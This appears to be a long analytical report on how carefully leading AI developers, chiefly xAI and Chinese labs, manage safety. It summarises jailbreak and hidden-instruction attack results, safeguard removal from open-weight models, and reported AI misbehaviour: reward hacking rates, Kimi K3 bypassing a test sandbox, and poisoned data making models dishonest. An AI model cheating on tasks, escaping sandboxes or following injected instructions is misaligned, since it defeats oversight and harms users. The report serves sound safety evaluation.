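In May 2026, all four companies' chatbots failed a simpler test. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. The investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and needed less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

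This can be reconciled with FAR.AI's findings. FAR.AI would not count a jailbreak that worked on 60% of the requests in a field as universal, but someone planning one violent attack might need only a few answers. The investigators also ran their tests before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), they ran four covert tests across two scenarios. That is far too few to rank the companies, but it is good evidence that the leaders' products did not reliably refuse people planning violence.

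The leaders' defences may also be weaker outside the fields that worry them most. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a simple prompt that had made ChatGPT produce graphic images also worked on Grok.

OpenAI's good results are fairly recent. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were the most likely to comply with malicious prompts, including ones about terrorist attacks. Timm and colleagues attribute the later improvement to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. Other developers could catch up in the same way, since a published defence exists for every weakness FAR.AI found, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

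### Cheating and hidden instructions

A model that refuses to help terrorists may still behave badly when an honest user gives it an ordinary task. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers both problems with 17 benchmarks. One of them measures *reward hacking*, which means exploiting loopholes to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica gives these rates:

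- GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%
- Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%
- Grok 4.7: 50.9%
- Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8%

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. The benchmark has only 25 scenarios, each worth four percentage points, so the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 means little. The gap between those two and the xAI and Google models is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

In August 2026, however, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that recent evaluations suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was particularly prone to cheating. Sol was one of the two models that had just withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. For someone worried about loss of control, the cheating matters more than the resistance to attacks, although cheating on a test is only a small-scale sign of that danger.

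Gray Swan also tests resistance to hidden instructions, which attackers place in emails, web pages or other material that a model reads for a user. Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with Anthropic's models close behind. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

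Even a rate of 2.3% is a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each set of 15 attacks had an independent 2.3% chance of success, at least one of ten sets would succeed about 21% of the time. Public competitions have shown that repeated attempts work. Zou, Lin and colleagues, in *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports a later competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and found weaknesses in all of them. Gray Swan's tracker shows that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weaken under sustained attack.

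Google therefore has both the best results on one of Gray Swan's tests and some of the worst on another. This may be partly because Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line, so comparing it with OpenAI's flagship is somewhat unfair. But OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding cheating, so any Gemini 4 model in that test came eighth or lower. And Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did badly in FAR.AI's comparison, was Google's flagship at the time.

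### Gray Swan's customers

Gray Swan has business reasons to stay on good terms with some of the companies it ranks. Its *Latest News* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

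The results don't look like simple favouritism. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, yet Nvidia's model did worst on hidden instructions. Google, which isn't on Gray Swan's list of customers, did best on that test. A more likely problem is that companies that practise against Gray Swan's attacks will do better on its tests than on unfamiliar ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also helped design the competition Dziemian describes. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, built its own set of attacks and still found OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, so this familiarity probably doesn't explain their whole advantage.

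### How far other tests agree

The security company F5 ranks AI models each month by how well they resist attack. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the models ranked that August, which is consistent with FAR.AI's findings on both models.

F5's earlier figures for OpenAI agree less well with FAR.AI's results. In May, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 65, well below the 92 it gave Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5. Less than two months later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Nano had also just fallen from 91 to 75, so a high ranking may not last from one month to the next.

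Whether Google or xAI ranks higher also depends on the test. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models, none of them Anthropic's. GPT-5.2 came first in every part of the comparison. On standard tests of harmful requests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 67%. But under attack, Grok scored 46% and Gemini 41%, even though Ma and colleagues describe Grok as last or nearly last throughout. GPT-5.2 scored only 54% under attack. In attacks that combined text with images, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL also did better than Gemini, 79% to 75%.

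Some developers far from the frontier do well when nobody tries to trick their models. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, which sent single requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and used no jailbreaks. The safest were Anthropic's Claude and the Abu Dhabi-based Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon3, with the Chinese company MiniMax's model close behind. The institute has never set a capability record, so a developer can build a model that refuses such requests without leading in capability. A weaker model may also lack some dangerous knowledge, which could make it look safer in a test that measures how much help people receive.

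About a third of all responses in the pilot gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would provide. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42% of those in which the user claimed to be doing research.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Many open-weight models are easy to attack even with their safeguards in place. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them for Cisco in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded between about 26% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. The wide range suggests that developers who publish weights can still differ greatly in how much effort they put into safeguards. F5 Labs (2026) found in July that some open-weight models were becoming more secure. But Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was nearly as capable as Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 47 for security, compared with 93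 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Training an open-weight model to refuse more often does little to stop someone determined to misuse it. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. The only remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, which the user can change.

This training is easy to remove. The Financial Times removed it from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, according to Dagens PS's *Enkla verktyg tar bort chattbotarnas restriktioner*. The maker of one removal tool says people have used it to produce more than 3,500 modified models, with about 13 million downloads in total. *Guardrails Under Test* found that two models without their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests. It also warns that removing the training can make a model less capable, especially a large one, so the modified version may be less dangerous than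 the original's benchmark scores suggest.

However, people can still use large models that lack many safeguards. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that an American startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards within about a month of the original's release. GLM-5.3 is the open-weight model that roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at writing attacks on known software flaws. Most people can't afford the hardware to run a model of that size, but they don't need it if a company runs a stripped version for them.

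Closed models have had a similar weakness. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) showed that customers could easily remove the safeguards from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let them fine-tune, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. A company that discovers this can restrict or withdraw the service. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI said his team needed about 30 minutes to break some developers' latest models and about five hours for others. He said he had seen much less progress in protecting models whose weights an attacker can change.

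Tests of open-weight models still help honest users, who have no reason to remove protections against hidden instructions. The risk of deliberate misuse depends mainly on whether the model has the dangerous ability at all. A draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, rates cyber jailbreaks partly by what an attacker gains over existing tools. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores zero for capability gain, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*. By that measure, the leaders' safeguards lose much of their value once a downloadable model matches the abilities of the leaders' models.

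## What does xAI show about wealth and caution?

xAI is the clearest test of whether resources make a developer careful. Musk founded it in 2023 as what he said would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). It has since built the world's largest operating AI data centre and come within about a point of the capability record, but the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing safety grade.

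### Resources

xAI's data centres are called Colossus. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a big nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about 25 times its figure for GPT-4. By xAI's own account, Grok 4 took more than ten times as much processing power as the previous version, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports. That doesn't fit Epoch AI's estimates, which put Grok 4 only slightly above Grok 3, unless xAI was counting only one stage of training.

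SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. Between those two events, SpaceX prepared for the largest stock market listing ever.

The company even has computing power to spare. A deal with Anthropic in May led Krietzberg (2026) to ask, in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, whether xAI was abandoning the frontier race to rent out chips. Reflection, an open-source AI start-up, then agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029 for hardware in Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). A hundred safety researchers earning a million dollars a year each would cost less than one month of that rent, so lack of money can't explain xAI's weak safety record.

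### A late start

xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 10 February 2025, applied only to future models that the company had not begun to develop. xAI promised an updated version within three months, but took six.

xAI released Grok 4 in the meantime, on 9 July. Nolan (2025) notes in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model came without a system card (also called a model card), the report on risks and safety tests that other leading laboratories publish. xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

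xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* on 20 August 2025, six weeks after releasing the model. The delay mattered because Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, on a test of practical virology on which human experts scored 22%. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had put filters against bioweapons requests on all its products. The card doesn't include the date xAI added them, so outsiders still can't tell whether they were there at launch.

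xAI also reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even when testers used jailbreaks. FAR.AI's attacks succeeded far more often against Grok 4.5 a year later. The models and tests differ, but a low failure rate in a company's own tests is clearly weak evidence of how a model will stand up to outsiders.

### The limits of 2025

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published on the same day as the card, set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. It also had to keep its dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a public set of 1,000 questions that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. Grok 4's rate was 43%, so it met the standard.

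The second limit was the only one for loss of control, and it is hard to defend because a model could lie on 49% of the questions and still pass. A model that answered every question honestly but sabotaged its work when nobody was watching would also pass.

The framework also allowed exceptions, since the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. xAI gave the sensible example that it might provide a model with dangerous cyber abilities to trusted defenders. But the framework didn't limit exceptions to such cases or name anyone who had to approve them.

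xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that news broke on the same day that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. A week later, Musk said an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. If he was right, the claim was false when xAI made it, because an outside thief could recruit an insider with the same access.

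xAI revised the framework on 30 December to comply with a new California law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both limits but adopted the law's broader definition of catastrophe. The threshold fell from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage stayed the same.

### What the current framework requires

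xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, is stricter on paper. It allows the company to develop or release a model only if the company judges the risks acceptable, and it requires an evaluation of the model before public release. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year.

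xAI's treatment of cyber attacks changed most. In December, xAI relied on its models' refusals because it thought the models were less capable than a human professional. By June, it accepted that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help and listed filters and monitoring as additional defences.

This version came out after the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its Summer 2026 index. The institute's reviewers had complained that xAI's procedures didn't connect a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. They also found no tests of whether Grok could automate AI research and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

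The new framework only partly addresses the first complaint. xAI now rules out releasing a model that poses an unacceptable risk, but it doesn't publish a definition of "unacceptable". The framework mentions risk tiers without describing them, drops both numerical limits, and doesn't specify who makes the final judgement. The old limit was lax, but anyone could run MASK to check whether a model had exceeded it. Outsiders have no comparable way to show that a release breaks the new rule.

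xAI still does not list AI research among the main risks. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) does include three tests under the heading "R&D enablement", which cover some of what the reviewers asked about. But the card presents AI research as one of the model's improved skills.

### The image scandal

Advocacy groups had warned about Grok's image tool months before the scandal. ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform* reports that a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked regulators to investigate the tool's "spicy" mode, which could produce nude videos.

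In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began using Grok to undress people in photographs. SpaceDaily reports that the prompts could be as simple as "put her in a bikini" and that several countries banned Grok.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January. It classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the nonprofit counted 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Scaled up, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including an estimated 23,000 that appeared to show children.

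The sample is large enough for the overall estimate. The figure for children is less certain because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. Classification mistakes could matter more. The New York Times (2026) reached a lower total of at least 1.8 million, but it counted only images of women and described its method as conservative. Both totals are large for a few days' use of one feature.

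xAI's frameworks had presented Grok's public presence on X as a safety advantage, because the company could watch for problems and respond rapidly. They were describing catastrophic risks, so the scandal isn't a direct test of that claim. Still, X announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people only on 14 January, more than two weeks after the period in the study began. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing people after that. In early February, Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented, according to NDTV.

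### The states' lawsuits and xAI's reply

Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX on 23 November 2026, the first states to sue it over allegations that Grok made child sex abuse images. Both accuse the company of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, filtering of prompts and images, and independent evaluation, as Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*.

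Virginia's allegation about motive matters more to the objection. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the state alleges that Musk led a decision to use sexual content to win users for a "lagging product", and that the company removed standard safeguards to do it. These claims are unproven, but if they are true, being behind gave a rich company a reason to be less careful.

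Oregon cites a rise in the reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to a national tip line, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. This evidence is ambiguous because the rise could reflect more abuse or a more thorough search for it.

The company told Silverman that protecting children is non-negotiable and blamed users who deliberately broke its rules and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It said it tightened protections promptly, screens every prompt and image, and reports offenders to the police. It is also suing at least two people for allegedly misusing Grok. Its account of determined rule-breakers may fit the worst material, but it is hard to reconcile with the one-line requests that produced many of the other images.

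The scandal is only indirect evidence of how xAI would handle the risk of biological weapons, which received far more attention in its frameworks. But outsiders had predicted the misuse, it happened on a platform under the same owner, and the first fix was incomplete. A company that struggled with this may also struggle with a danger that nobody has predicted.

### Inside the company

Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who became president of the Center for AI Safety, sued in June 2026. He claims that xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. According to his lawsuit, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, Claims Journal reports.

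This is one former employee's account, but it gives some reason to doubt that xAI's record simply reflects its founder's views. If Kim is right, a founder who worries about AI and has plenty of money may still fail to get the testing he wants.

xAI has also changed a great deal since then. Its co-founders have all left, and Musk has said the company "was not built right first time around", according to The Signal. The rebuilding hasn't prevented basic mistakes. In 2026, users discovered that xAI's coding tool could upload the entire directory in which they ran it, and one said it had taken his passwords and private documents, Willison reports. Musk promised to delete the data, and the company disabled the feature.

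### Signs of improvement

xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it evaluates safety throughout development and actively hires safety researchers. Its recent models give that some support. Grok 4 depended heavily on its system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. By April 2026, xAI was training Grok to reason about its refusal policy and to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, as xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes. Training of this kind should be more robust than an instruction that a clever user can talk the model out of following.

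The results are mixed, since Grok 4.5 resisted FAR.AI's expert better than its predecessor only in biology.

xAI's disclosure has clearly improved. The model card for Grok 4.6 is dated 12 August 2026, the day the model was released, and covers cyber and biological risks, jailbreaks, child safety and honesty. Five days later, xAI corrected several of the results, including those for honesty and self-harm.

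Much of this followed outside pressure. xAI wrote its December framework for California's law, and the June version follows the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which xAI has signed. The Future of Life Institute noticed that other leading companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that regulation changed what xAI publishes more than wealth did, though its models were also becoming more capable and attracting more scrutiny.

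### How near the frontier

xAI would matter less if it were far behind. Grok 4 nearly took the record in July 2025, and Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Signal. xAI's own comparisons put Grok 4.6 second only to Claude Opus 5 on a broad test of professional work. It did much worse on very long programming tasks, completing 32% of them, compared with 50% for Opus 5. Outside organisations ran both tests, though xAI chose which results to include.

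By November, xAI was behind again. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and that Grok 5 should overtake Opus 5.5 in two or three months. He offered no test results to support this forecast. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, so even if he is right, xAI will have taken about four months to catch up.

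### What one company can prove

xAI disproves the claim that enough money will make any developer careful. It can't show whether money usually helps, because there is no poorer version of xAI to compare it with. A company with the same managers and a tenth of the budget might have had no biology filters at all.

Several features of xAI could explain its record. It is young, it has been trying to catch up for most of its history, and one man has unusual power over it. Any of these could outweigh the effect of wealth, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects. An older company with an independent board might respond differently to the same resources.

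However, xAI mostly lacks measures that cost almost nothing compared with a data centre, such as publishing a model card on launch day, defining an unacceptable risk and naming the person who can stop a release. Wealth lets a company pay for tests and filters, but it doesn't make the company commit to acting on the results.

One exception also weakens the objection more than it would weaken a claim about averages, because the weakest-link argument holds if even one careless developer has a dangerous model. xAI has repeatedly come within months of the frontier. Musk could afford to make it the most careful laboratory in the industry, but he could abandon that policy as quickly as he adopted it.

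## How careful are the leading Chinese developers?

The best early-2026 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot trailed the frontier by five to eight and a half months, close enough to matter to the weakest-link argument. These companies have published much less about catastrophic risk than the leading American ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published a safety framework by June 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including South Korea's Naver and Abu Dhabi's G42, but no Chinese company. Later in 2026, however, Z.ai and Moonshot each held something back because of the risk of cyber attacks.

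### Promises made in Seoul and Beijing

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they considered intolerable. Of the four Chinese developers, only Z.ai signed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments, but also that compliance was patchy worldwide. Z.ai still had no framework two years after it signed.

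In December 2024, Chinese companies (17, according to China Daily) made their own voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part in the renewal.

### DeepSeek

In 2025, the US government's CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the DeepSeek models far more vulnerable to jailbreaks and to hijacking by hidden instructions. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, they also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

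CAISI is a US government body, and its evaluation was part of a national plan to keep America ahead in AI, so it had a reason to publicise DeepSeek's weaknesses. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can check whether the models are as easy to jailbreak as CAISI claims. The finding about Party narratives is weak evidence of how DeepSeek handles catastrophic risks.

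These results are old, and CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured capability, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards have improved. DeepSeek does work on some behaviour that people associate with loss of control. In October 2026, Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, covered DeepSeek's method for reducing reward hacking in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

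It is harder to find out what DeepSeek tests before a release. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a copy to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous bad actors could make the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have run such tests privately.

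### Alibaba

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company behind the Qwen models, is far larger than the other three. It divides safety work between the Qwen team, which deals with the model itself, and the company's security team. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Alibaba's models did better than expected on safety benchmarks. They also found the company more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

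Even so, Alibaba got an F for risk assessment. A model can refuse most harmful requests while its developer knows little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Alibaba has given outsiders some evidence that its models refuse such requests, but much less about how much harm the models could do.

### Z.ai

Z.ai discloses more than DeepSeek or Alibaba. The institute's reviewers credited it with useful arrangements for responding to incidents and some protection against threats from models it uses internally. But they found no clear governance structure and no channel for whistleblowers.

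In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cyber security risk, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The model was good at finding security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also offered to let the maintainers of open-source software scan their code with a GLM model, which could help them fix flaws before attackers had the same tool.

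This is close to the objection's picture of a careful leader, which finds a dangerous ability and helps defenders before others have it. But the delay was temporary. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, and an American startup soon offered a version without many of the safeguards.

### Moonshot

The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Moonshot, so most of the evidence comes from Moonshot's recent releases. When UK AISI and CAISI tested its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the fact that K3 attempted attacks doesn't show that its safeguards were weaker than theirs.

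TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then published Kimi K3's weights. In August, researchers said K3 had bypassed a UK AISI *sandbox* (an isolated environment for testing software), according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Moonshot was more cautious with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed about twice as often, though it still did better than its predecessor. Nobody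 outside the company had verified these figures.

Filtering the training data suits an open-weight model better than training it to refuse. Users who remove refusal training recover abilities the model already has, but they have to teach it any ability it never acquired. That may not be very difficult with a model that already programs well, but it takes more skill than running a removal tool.

Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." This is a weak limit for a company that is behind, because Moonshot could publish a model as good at hacking as the best one that Anthropic or OpenAI keeps behind filters and still stay within it. The limit also rises whenever one of those companies builds a model that is better at hacking.

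Still, Moonshot gave up some performance, which is better evidence of caution than a promise would be. It announced the change a week after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI with strong hacking abilities, so it may have been preparing for new rules as well as acting on its own concerns.

### What Chinese law covers

Chinese developers face strict AI regulation, but most of it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes strict content controls and a licensing regime. The cyberspace regulator sets out safety tests for AI models, and Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* says a substantial part of these tests is about whether models align with the Communist Party's definition of safety.

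Moonshot's models show this effect. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. In English, Spanish and Arabic, Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored. Moonshot was therefore able to restrict what its model said in the language Chinese censors would care about most. But the safeguards on its next major model, K3, did not stop testers from attempting cyber attacks.

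For frontier risks, officials have mostly issued guidance. The main document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee that writes cyber security standards. It classifies risks, pairs them with technical and administrative countermeasures, and gives safety guidelines for developers. In the preface, TC260 says AI is beginning to improve itself, and calls for vigilance in case AI develops beyond what humans can foresee and control. But it also makes promoting innovation the first priority. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the previous edition might serve as a technical reference and a basis for future policy.

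Concern about loss of control has reached the top of the government, but it is unclear how that will affect developers. Xi Jinping mentioned the danger in a July 2026 speech, his first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* doubts that this shows he is worried about misaligned AI in the sense that safety researchers use. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control of AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

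Binding rules on AI agents may come soon. In May 2026, three government bodies identified "operational loss of control" as a security risk for agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The Standard reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

The most specific proposal came in October, when two ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would prohibit exports of AI with a high success rate at writing malicious code, escaping sandboxes or replicating itself. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of any model that had at least two trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, or ranked in the top ten of a leaderboard.

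China's commerce ministry said one purpose of the draft was to keep AI under human control. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that in recent years the list has mainly covered technologies that give China leverage over other countries, so safety is probably not the only motive. Because the draft concerns exports, a company could still build a dangerous model and use it in China.

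Its effect on open-weight models is uncertain. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the government has promised simpler, sometimes automatic, licensing for open-source AI. In late November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reported that companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies, but that the scope of the rules was still unsettled.

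### Is obeying the law enough?

Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of legal compliance rather than a research priority of their own, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a report on the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They have an incentive to do so, because regulators can keep a product off the market if it fails a required test, while extra tests take time and staff.

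The Future of Life Institute's reviewers call complete reliance on government guidance for highly advanced AI "complete passivity." They also think the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflect the country's regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. The criticism of passivity is hard to answer for new dangers, because a developer can examine its model long before a regulator does. If the developer waits for instructions, there may be nobody looking for problems that officials have not thought of.

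The best reply is that a company can abandon its own promise more easily than it can ignore a law. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Chinese regulators, by contrast, can fine a company or suspend its service. But strict enforcement helps only with the dangers that the rules cover, and rules about political content don't stop a model from helping someone attack a power grid.

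This reply would be much stronger if China adopted a demanding standard for agents. An article in Lawfare also predicts rules on cyber safety, because people will use Chinese open-weight models for hacking and some of the attacks will embarrass the Party. If that is right, binding rules may come only after the harm has begun.

Several people told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions make Chinese AI less safe because they leave labs less computing power for testing. This is plausible for long evaluations that need a lot of computing power. But export controls were the main grievance the Asia Society heard in Shanghai, so the argument is convenient for people who want them lifted. A company also needs almost no chips to write a safety framework or set up a whistleblowing channel.

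### Chinese research on severe risks

The most detailed Chinese work on catastrophic risk comes from outside the four companies. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets out a process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier models. The laboratory also tests models for these risks, and its first report covered cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI agents. According to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, no model could complete a full cyber attack, but frontier models were better than human experts at detecting errors in biological laboratory procedures.

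The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), lists 13 models. Eight are Chinese, including models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, and the other five are from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The list includes no DeepSeek models. The update has new experiments on five of the seven risks but none on collusion or on biological and chemical weapons, so it provides little evidence on whether newer models had become more useful for making a pathogen.

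In the cyber tests, models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult hacking puzzles but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. They were also poor at correcting their mistakes. These limits were already easing by July, when Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones.

The results on loss of control are more worrying. Liu and colleagues found that corrupting as little as 1% to 5% of the training data could make a model dishonest in unrelated areas. They also found that agents that add to their own memories and tools as they work could pick up unsafe shortcuts, and that explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection. The results on manipulation are more encouraging, because a new training method cut the shift in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62%.

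The report shows that a state-backed Chinese laboratory takes seriously the same dangers that Western safety researchers do. It doesn't show that Moonshot or Alibaba would stop a release if their models did badly on the tests, since neither the framework nor the tests bind either company.

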